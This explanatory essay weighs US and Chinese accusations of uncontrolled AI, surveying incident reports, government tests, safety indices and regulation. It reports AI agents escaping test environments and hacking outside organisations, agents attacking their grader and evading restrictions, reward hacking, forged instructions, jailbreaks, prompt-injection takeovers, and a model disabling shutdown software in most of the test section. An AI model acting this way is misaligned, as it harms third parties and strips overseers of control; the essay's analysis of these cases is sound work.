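Direct statements of the fear that China might hide an AI accident are hard to find, but the reasoning behind it can be reconstructed. American accidents came to light because the companies, outside researchers and victims such as Hugging Face could all speak about them. The Chinese government censors the press and regards AI as a matter of national security, so fewer people could expose a laboratory that wanted to hide an escape. Other countries might learn of the danger only when an agent appeared in their own networks, and their engineers would have had no chance to learn from the earlier near misses.

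Amodei (2026) came close to this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", meaning the risks that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. But "carefully preventing" is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei recalls the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them, and adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

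To show that Chinese laboratories are more reckless than this, an accuser would need to know what happens inside them. Their secrecy makes the fear reasonable, but it also hides that evidence. Open release helps a little, because anyone can test the files of a published Chinese model for bad behaviour, while outsiders have no access to the files of Claude or GPT. But outsiders still cannot check what a Chinese model did in the laboratory before publication, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a private laboratory test.

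The planned incident channel between the two governments addresses this problem. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech in New York in November, described a wider dialogue in which the governments would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The arrangement commits neither country to slow down. Bessent's willingness to set it up suggests that he considers a hidden accident a real risk and thinks Beijing might be persuaded to report one.

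### If an authoritarian state leads

In his essay, Amodei called for slower AI development but also described a Chinese lead as a "grave danger" to Americans and everyone else. He argued that even if Chinese projects avoided accidents, they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones. Three days later, Bessent told Congress that "it does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

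Amodei had described in a January essay what he thought an autocracy could do with powerful AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists four tools from that essay: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and an AI strategist that he called a "virtual Bismarck". The worry about the weapons is that they could remove an old check on rulers. A government that wants to crush its opponents or invade a neighbour needs thousands of people to obey, and some may refuse. If a handful of officials can command an army of drones, they don't need anyone else to cooperate. Amodei applies this worry to democracies too, but a one-party state has fewer courts, elections and newspapers that could restrain its leaders.

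His company, Anthropic, has published a paper describing how such a lead might come about. In its scenario for 2028, Washington leaves gaps in its chip controls and Chinese laboratories almost catch up. Beijing then expands its AI-powered surveillance and repression, and Huawei's data centres win customers abroad with cheaper models that are good enough, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic adds that a neck-and-neck race would erode safety standards.

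Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. To field drones, a country needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as a better model, and its advantage must survive the other side's countermeasures and the next model release. Bauschard's sharpest objection is that Amodei fears AI in general may escape human control, yet assumes when writing about China that it will obey the Chinese government.

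Amodei can partly answer this, because his two dangers are alternatives. Either the Chinese systems escape control, or they obey and make Beijing dominant, and neither outcome is good for other countries. But Beijing faces the same alternatives from an American lead. In January Amodei wrote that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". China's security minister, Chen Yixin, could have cited that as proof when he warned in September that AI in hostile hands could threaten "our political, institutional, and ideological security", as quoted in KDLL's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

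Chinese commentators focused on Amodei's motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with him, said that technology companies have strong incentives to exaggerate AI's power and danger, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models and would gain from restrictions on them. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make Amodei's argument wrong.

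### Staying ahead

Bessent proposes to counter attacks with Chinese models by keeping American laboratories at the frontier, so that they can supply the defences. The White House calls its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

Developers who want a lead for the sake of safety support much of the same policy. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that advanced chips and chipmaking tools are the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In its paper on 2028, Anthropic says the main task is to avoid "squandering our advantage" and estimates that tighter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei hopes such measures will widen the gap over the next three to five years.

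Bessent wants the lead for protection. Amodei does too, but he also wants to use some of it to slow down, because he thinks American companies can safely slow down by as much time as they are ahead and no more. A lead of six and a half months would allow about half a year of extra work on safety, and a lead of 24 months would allow two years. He therefore asks the United States both to slow down and to extend its lead, which The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes as an unresolved tension. Doing both is possible only if the controls slow China by more than the Americans slow themselves.

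Using a lead over China to slow down also requires somebody to decide when the lead is large enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Amodei himself wants the lead to be "as large as possible". Qian argues that Americans have kept describing China as about to catch up, even though Chinese models have consistently trailed on tests of general ability, because the anxiety comes from other things, such as China's resources and ambitions. If she is right, a bigger lead will not make Washington feel safe enough to slow down.

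Staying ahead of China addresses the fear of an authoritarian lead better than it addresses the fears of criminal misuse and hidden accidents. Criminals could still use Chinese models they have already downloaded. Better American models may find software flaws sooner, but Artex mostly succeeds against organisations that have not fixed the flaws they already know about. A lead also doesn't let Americans see inside Chinese laboratories, and trying to keep it may make Beijing less willing to give them access. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power.

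A lead in AI models also depends on preventing their theft. On 4 December the *Financial Times*, citing security reviews, reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were still vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had conducted the reviews without access to Anthropic's systems.

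## The case against making the accusation

A third group of writers would advise each government not to blame the other country, even if American agents do escape and Chinese companies do publish models that help criminals. These writers think the blame adds to a danger that both countries share.

The argument against making the accusation grew out of an older complaint about talk of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined what such talk could do by itself, as well as the effects an actual race could have. The risks they named were cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the rhetoric had some basis in fact, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

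Rendall and colleagues have since added that a country that races may lose anyway, and that a race could make war more likely, perhaps over Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. People could also lose control of AI systems altogether, which would be as bad for the winner as for everyone else.

Most of these critics wrote about the claim that a rival might win the AI race, not the claim that a rival is careless. Officials such as Bessent usually make both claims together, so the criticism applies to many accusations of uncontrolled AI. It does not apply when the accuser asks only for an accident report.

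### Is there a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, went further in 2025 than he had in 2018. In an essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China did not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was close, the top leaders had not made it a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They saw a race among American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

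In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, who wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, describes technology companies using the threat of China to influence policy. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal.

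A company can profit from a claim that is true, so these examples show only that the claim deserves checking. Liu's evidence about China is more useful. Beijing's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led project would need.

Some of this is becoming out of date. China's five-year plan of March 2026 does cautiously mention exploring paths to general AI. Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cites Qian's argument that China is further along towards self-improving AI than many people in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. Ó hÉigeartaigh's word for the race story, "fiction", fits the claim that the Chinese state is rushing to build AGI, but not the claim that Chinese companies are a few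 months behind American ones.

According to a Lawfare critique of the race metaphor, competition in AI has no finish line, and rivals quickly copy what the leader knows. This argument does not depend on what Beijing intends. If it is right, falling behind is bad but not final, and Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" is an exaggeration.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's main fear is that the story could become true because people believe it. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, a collection of essays from Cambridge University also argues that the framing has power less because it is accurate than because people may make it accurate by acting on it.

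### How blame could feed a race

Applied to accusations of uncontrolled AI, the argument runs like this:

1. Officials in one country accuse the other of letting dangerous AI loose. Falling behind now looks worse to their own public, because the country could lose its safety as well as sales and prestige.
2. People accept more risk to avoid a worse loss. Tests, rules and pauses start to look like gifts to a reckless rival.
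3. The rival sees faster work, looser rules and tighter chip controls. It already believed that the first country's AI was unchecked, and it takes all this as proof.
4. The rival makes its own accusation more loudly, and its developers gain the same excuse to hurry.

An invented example shows how the second step works. Suppose three more months of testing would cut a laboratory's chance of a disastrous accident from 4 to 2 per cent, but would raise the chance that a rival gets ahead by five percentage points. If an accident counts as a loss of 100 and a rival's lead as a loss of 10, the tests reduce the expected loss from an accident by 2 and increase the expected loss from a rival's lead by 0.5, so they are worth doing. Now suppose an accusation convinces the laboratory's managers that the rival is reckless and that its lead would be a loss of 60. The increase becomes 3, which outweighs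 the reduction of 2, so the managers skip the tests even though their own system is as dangerous as before.

Even if the rival is so reckless that skipping safety tests seems justified, a country that skips them may give up safety without gaining a lead, because the rival may speed up in response. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too.

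All four steps can happen even when the accusation is true, so these critics object to accurate accusations too. But none of the steps is inevitable. Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel during these quarrels.

### When a safety warning sounds like containment

Accusations may also discredit people in the accused country who argue for caution. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that before the September talks, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television warned that AI safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Chinese officials had watched Washington use national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and they feared that safety would be the next justification.

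Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told the state newspaper Global Times that Washington was focusing more on containing China and risked neglecting safety (Chen Qingrui, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). He added that AI rules should not be used to hold other countries back.

At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said the new American AI plan had made it very hard for colleagues who want guardrails to argue their case in China, because it opened by announcing a race for "global dominance". This account comes from Samm Sacks, an American scholar who was at the meeting and is quoted in Transformer.

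Americans who want cooperation face the same problem. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international AI rules, conservatives criticised him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The Week quoted the Republican congresswoman Kat Cammack as writing that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". Listeners who think a warning helps the enemy have a reason to ignore it, whatever the evidence.

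These are only a few remarks, and some of the speakers have interests of their own. Beijing can dismiss even a fair demand for safety as containment. In the published remarks, Xin criticised American anxiety but not Chinese accusations. Three days later, the same newspaper carried the Ministry of State Security's complaint about OpenAI's agents.

The critics propose modest alternatives. Samm Sacks told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create political space by acknowledging risks to both countries. The Korea Times column proposes that each government learn what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, without either having to trust the other, and that they keep these talks separate from their economic competition. Both proposals allow criticism, but they would have officials describe an escape as a problem that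 any advanced laboratory might have, which is easier when the escape happened in their own country.

### The case for naming offenders

Some accusations are true, and people who want cooperation sometimes make them. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) called for talks between the American and Chinese governments. They also wrote that Chinese open models are riskier than American ones, citing an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably.

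Staying silent also has drawbacks. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported any safety test results with a release over the past year. If nobody may criticise the other five, they save the cost of testing and publishing and lose nothing by it. A government that tolerates careless laboratories likewise gains speed, while other countries share the damage from an accident.

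The United States has publicly shamed China over computer security before, with some success. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies and a trade union, publicly naming the officers, their unit and the victims. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. But in September 2015, with the Obama administration considering sanctions, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies.

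In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that successful break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen since mid-2014. It credited public exposure, American pressure and Xi's reforms of the army, which had begun for other reasons. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The indictments helped to produce a rule and probably contributed to a few years of fewer break-ins, though nobody can say how much of the decline they caused.

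The hackers in that case were army officers, and Beijing could order them to stop. It could also accept the rule without admitting to having broken it. An accusation of "uncontrolled AI" is much harder for the accused government to act on, because no order or promise would obviously satisfy the accuser. Bessent's complaint about guardrails could become more like the indictments if he named the models, the tests they fail and the result he would accept. Australia's complaint to OpenAI was that specific, and Australia quickly got a technical briefing.

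Loss of control also differs from espionage in that no government wants it to happen. Shaming a company might lead it to build better barriers around its agents, but might equally lead it to keep quiet about the next escape. American developers that published their accidents supplied much of the evidence now used against their country, and laboratories elsewhere could conclude that they should not publish theirs.

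The case for naming those responsible is therefore strongest for published models, which outsiders can test without the maker's cooperation. It is weakest for accidents inside a laboratory, which the public may learn about only if the laboratory reports them. A government that wants to criticise accidents without discouraging developers from reporting them could punish concealment more harshly than the accident itself. Albanese came close to doing this when he complained about how long OpenAI had taken to tell him.

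### Where the three positions part

Critics of the United States and critics of China disagree about whose AI is under less control. The argument against making the accusation does not depend on who is right, but governments need an answer to decide which models to test, which companies to question and whose promises to rely on. Incident records, guardrail tests and the laws each country enforces are all relevant, but an accuser who mixes these measures can always find one on which the other country looks worse.

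Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall expect accusations to cause more racing, while defenders of naming expect them to put pressure on careless developers. Accusations may also change little, because companies want customers and governments want power whatever their officials say about each other. To tell which view is right, researchers would have to find changes in spending, rules or export controls that followed an accusation and would not have happened without it. That is hard because the officials who accuse China also want American companies to win, and this aim may explain both the accusation and the policy that follows it.

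The positions also differ on what restraint would achieve. David Sacks thinks that slowing down would "hand the whole ball game to China". Amodei would slow down, but only as far as the American lead allows. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety on its own as well as through agreements, partly to avoid provoking China into a race it has not yet joined. Their advice depends on China noticing the restraint and having less reason to hurry as a result. If Chinese companies are mainly trying to win customers or keep up with each other, they may not slow down.

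Disclosure may lead a government to relax if it had overestimated its rival, or to speed up if it had underestimated it. The effect also depends on what a country reveals. Details of an accident can help another laboratory prevent the same one, but a rival that sees a new capability demonstrated learns what is possible and how far behind it is.

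## Which country's AI is under less control?

Every AI agent publicly shown to have broken into an outsider's computers without a person directing it was American. British and American government testers found that the guardrails on Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. These findings concern different accusations, and neither allows a fair comparison, because American accidents become public more easily than Chinese ones and the testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off.

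### The accidents

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, other American developers reviewed their own past tests. Anthropic and Meta found breaches they had not known about, The Straits Times reported. Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during tests, and a Meta model had reached the internet and hacked an outside firm, according to headlines listed by Insurance Journal (2026). OpenAI also kept finding more cases of its agents misbehaving and had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

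The best-known Chinese case is much milder. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 left a test environment and reached the internet. It did not try to break into anyone's website, and the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no direct harm.

Frontier Security, an American company, ran this test using free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had no part in the test, though some press accounts give the impression that it ran it. A representative of the institute told Bloomberg that Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims and that the trouble came from how Frontier had configured the software. Frontier partly agrees. It wrote in its own post on the test that the model had taken advantage of a faulty set-up, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*. So Kimi K3 went where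 it was not supposed to go, but nobody has shown that it could break out of a well-built environment.

Chinese laboratories have reported similar behaviour in their own models. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, read the technical papers they published in 2026. The laboratories all struggle with reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek reported agents that looked for answers outside the test environment. DeepSeek's model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training. No paper described an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused an incident in an outside party's systems.

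| System | What it did | Known effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, May and June | Used a German programmers' wiki to exchange ways of evading restrictions | Takeover of the site |
| OpenAI agent, June | Got round a block on an Australian Medicare portal | Access to non-public files with aggregated statistics |
| OpenAI agents, July | Left a test and looked for secret information that would help them in it | Break-in at Hugging Face |
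| Anthropic models | Hacked outsiders during tests | Three organisations breached |
| Meta model | Reached the internet and hacked an outsider | One firm breached |
| Kimi K3, August | Left a badly configured test environment | None |
| DeepSeek model | Looked for answers outside a test and tried to forge instructions | None reported, though DeepSeek's own systems went down |

Several accidents among the American entries may have had the same cause. Engadget reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta blamed escapes on an error by Irregular, an outside company that evaluated models for all three. That error does not explain the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents exploited a software flaw. The companies are still responsible for the testers they hire.

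Organisations are also responsible for how they respond after an AI incident. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute promptly brought in GitHub, the models' developers and the British and American authorities after a testing accident of its own. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how its chief strategy officer later apologised for the delay at a livestreamed parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

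### What the count leaves out

Suppose that laboratories in each country have 100 accidents in a year. If American laboratories publicly report 40 per cent of theirs and Chinese laboratories report 4 per cent, the public record will contain 40 American accidents and 4 Chinese ones. American AI will then look ten times as accident-prone, although both countries had the same number of accidents.

To estimate the true number of accidents, one would have to divide the published number by the share of accidents that companies publish, and nobody knows that share. If it is between 2 and 20 per cent for China, four published accidents could mean anywhere from 20 to 200 real ones, or from a fifth as many as the United States to twice as many.

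There are no publicly known cases of Chinese AI breaking into outside organisations, but this is also weaker evidence of control than it looks, because a clean record is reassuring only where accidents usually become public. If each accident had a 4 per cent chance of becoming public, 17 accidents would all stay hidden about half the time (0.96^17 ≈ 0.5). If each had a 40 per cent chance, the probability of all 17 staying hidden would be about one in 6,000.

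These percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to think the gap in disclosure is real. Neither country imposes a general legal duty to inform the public, so the law explains little of the gap. China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, and no federal law in the United States guarantees public disclosure. But companies do not always control how the public learns of an incident. The public first heard of the July break-in from Hugging Face, before OpenAI published its own account.

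A Chinese victim has less freedom to speak up, and many Chinese laboratories have no policy to protect whistleblowers. According to Colville, Z.ai built a public ledger of software flaws that its model GLM-5.3 had identified. The company said the ledger contained only flaws that were already public, but later took it down. The company now says on its website that future findings will go through state databases. Colville concludes that even a laboratory that wants to disclose something depends on the government.

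Chinese developers also publish few results from their safety tests. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those had results available by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. This is consistent with Concordia AI's finding that five of ten leading developers had published some results over the past year, because Concordia counted companies rather than individual releases.

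The 3.6 per cent figure does not measure how often companies disclose accidents, and the companies may have run many tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models, but the American percentage might also be low if it counted every minor version.

Secrecy probably does not explain the whole difference, because China cannot silence a victim in another country. If a Chinese laboratory's agent had broken into Hugging Face, the company could have announced the break-in just as freely, though it might not have been able to tell whose agent it was. The lack of any such case is some evidence that Chinese agents have done less damage abroad.

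Chinese models may have caused fewer accidents because they are less capable, not because their makers control them better. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies are debating, according to The Korea Times. If that is the reason, China's better record will last only until its models catch up. American laboratories also have more computing power, so they can run more agents. A fair comparison would therefore divide the number of accidents by the number of tasks. For example, a hundred accidents in ten million tasks would be a better record than fifty in one million.

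### Testing the models directly

Testing avoids part of the disclosure problem, because outsiders can run a published model without its maker's help. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, jointly tested Kimi K3. They measured how well it could attack computer systems and whether its guardrails would stop such attempts.

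The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best models in earlier tests. On another test, with 41 known flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of an attack. The best American models reached it for 20 of the flaws on average.

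The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The results show that Kimi K3 is the weaker attacker and that its guardrails did not prevent attacks. They do not show how often Claude or GPT would have refused the same tasks with safeguards on, which is how customers normally get them.

CAISI also has an interest in the result, because findings that make Chinese models look inferior and unsafe suit an administration that wants American AI to win. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests a political agenda and cites an independent index that showed a fairly steady gap. The British institute's part in the Kimi K3 test makes that result more credible. The FBI similarly found that DeepSeek's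 models put up little resistance to attackers who claimed to be doing authorised tests.

In a more direct but informal comparison from December 2025, researchers at the China Media Project used an old, simple trick to get instructions for making weapons and deadly drugs from DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. When they tried the same kind of prompt on ChatGPT, OpenAI closed their accounts, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. Developers have since replaced all these models. But Kerravala (2025), in *The Chinese AI Surge*, reported on a red-team analysis from the same period, in which testers deliberately attacked models and one Chinese model matched or beat Claude and GPT on safety.

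The most recent comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up that began publishing results for many companies' models in December 2026. It measures, among other things, how often an agent cheats to score well and how often attackers can take it over with instructions hidden in a document or web page. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these figures:

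- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8 per cent over 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated at a rate of 4.1 per cent.
- Two other American models did far worse. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.
- Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst cheats, and so were those from the American chipmaker Nvidia.
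- Hidden instructions took over one of Nvidia's open models 94.3 per cent of the time, the worst result of all. For Google's two best models the figure was below 3 per cent.

The best models are American, but so are several of the worst. Gray Swan found that open-weight models are generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. This explains part of the apparent difference between the countries, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself. It has also developed new tests with Nvidia, but this evidently did not lead to a good result for Nvidia.

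Chinese groups have also begun to publish unflattering results about Chinese models. In October Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing with members from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. The figure fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

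Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek. It warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and so might behave differently in normal use. The fall from 39 to 2 per cent is encouraging mainly for users who think to give the instruction.

Alibaba has compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Its researchers found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave a test environment in search of answers, Colville reports. Alibaba's finding about a competitor deserves some suspicion, but the company also reported that its own model made such attempts. The researchers did not measure whether any of them succeeded.

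### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates companies as well as their models. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous abilities, whistleblower protection and plans for keeping advanced AI under control. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) each received a D-. Elon Musk's xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed.

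The five American companies scored a simple average of about 1.8, and the three Chinese ones about 0.7, but xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies. In the category that includes safety benchmarks and harm to users, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. The experts gave no company more than a D+ for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival.

The index favors companies that publish a lot, because ten of its 37 indicators are about sharing information. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. The experts used evidence up to 3 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grade does not reflect the break-in. The index does not include Moonshot.

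In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems, so it has more reason to criticise the whole industry than to favour one country. Its panel included Zeng Yi, who directs a safety institute in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

### Rules that bind and rules that advise

The index attributes the three Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own safety leadership. The experts described a company's reliance on government guidance for controlling highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

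China's best-known guidance is its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version, released in September 2024, stated that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times. The second version, released a year later, added that AI's intelligence might suddenly leap. It also set out "preventing loss of control" as a principle.

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, according to Rediff. It identifies risks much closer to what agents were already doing, such as acquiring permissions without authorisation, bypassing safety controls and deceiving their evaluators.

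The framework only makes recommendations. SemiAnalysis found that it imposes no mandatory duties on developers based on how capable their models are. China's binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users, so a company can comply with them without assessing whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. This may be why China has both strict regulation and weak guardrails.

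The regulators started to fill that gap in May 2026, when they issued guidelines for AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision over what an agent does.

In China, the government-affiliated research institute CAICT has run AI safety tests since April 2024, and this year's include tests of agents and coding models, according to the newsletter ChinAI. When it started, China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes mainly represented the country in international discussions and did not seem to have the structure for testing frontier models itself (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*).

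The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, but some states have their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws apply specifically to frontier developers, but SemiAnalysis could not say the same of China's binding rules. Under the state laws, developers must report incidents to a state authority, which does not have to tell the public or a victim abroad.

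The US government has intervened without a law written for AI. In June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. It later lifted the restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess it. Although Beijing accuses the US government of leaving AI unchecked, the order against Fable 5 is a clear case of that government stopping a frontier model.

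But powers used in this way depend on the administration's wishes. Companies cannot know in advance what standard they have to meet, and a president can drop the checks overnight. Officials had worried about hackers using Fable 5, not about the model escaping. Approval before release also would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test inside the company.

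Three bills in Congress would strengthen federal control of AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The strongest, the draft SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have them test models before internal use as well as before release. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In the meantime, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

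### Charge by charge

The evidence of loss of control is much stronger for American companies than for Chinese ones. American companies have admitted that their agents entered other people's systems. But Chinese models show the same inclinations in tests, and accidents at Chinese laboratories are less likely to become known, so the evidence does not show that Chinese laboratories have better control. It shows only that American agents have done more known damage, probably in part because they are more capable.

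The evidence suggests that China's leading models have weaker guardrails than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of the difference comes from Chinese developers publishing their models' files. Import AI (2026) quotes a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that today's most advanced hacking abilities may soon be available "without the same safeguards". Nvidia's results show that an American open model can be just as vulnerable, so Bessent's plan to have more such models would add to this danger unless their makers found better protections.

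Nobody has made a comparable test of what armies leave to machines. The Future of Life Institute notes that AI-enabled targeting played a prominent part in the American campaign against Iran. When reporters pressed Anthropic's Dario Amodei on whether Claude had contributed to a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use had not crossed his company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. This does not prove Jiang Bin's charge, but it shows that even the supplier could not check. There is less evidence about the Chinese side. American officials allege that leading Chinese AI companies have military ties, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny, but such ties would not show whether a person or a machine decides to fire.

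Both governments have some controls on AI. China has more national rules, and they cover more of what ordinary users see. In the United States, some states have laws aimed at the most capable models, and the federal government has held models back. Both countries still leave a gap in their controls on testing inside laboratories before release, where the worst known accidents began. The charge of unleashing uncontrolled AI is easier to prove against Washington because Trump publicly rejected new guardrails, but Beijing has not required its frontier developers to show that their most capable models are safe either.

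## Do accusations speed up the race?

Accusations of uncontrolled AI are hard to link to any decision in 2026 to speed up AI development. Most measures that followed such accusations were already under way or had other motives. But an accusation can give a government a respectable reason to do what it already wants to do. The American fear of a "missile gap" from 1957 to 1961 also suggests that a build-up can continue after the alarm behind it has proved false.

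### From spoiled food to Chinese AI

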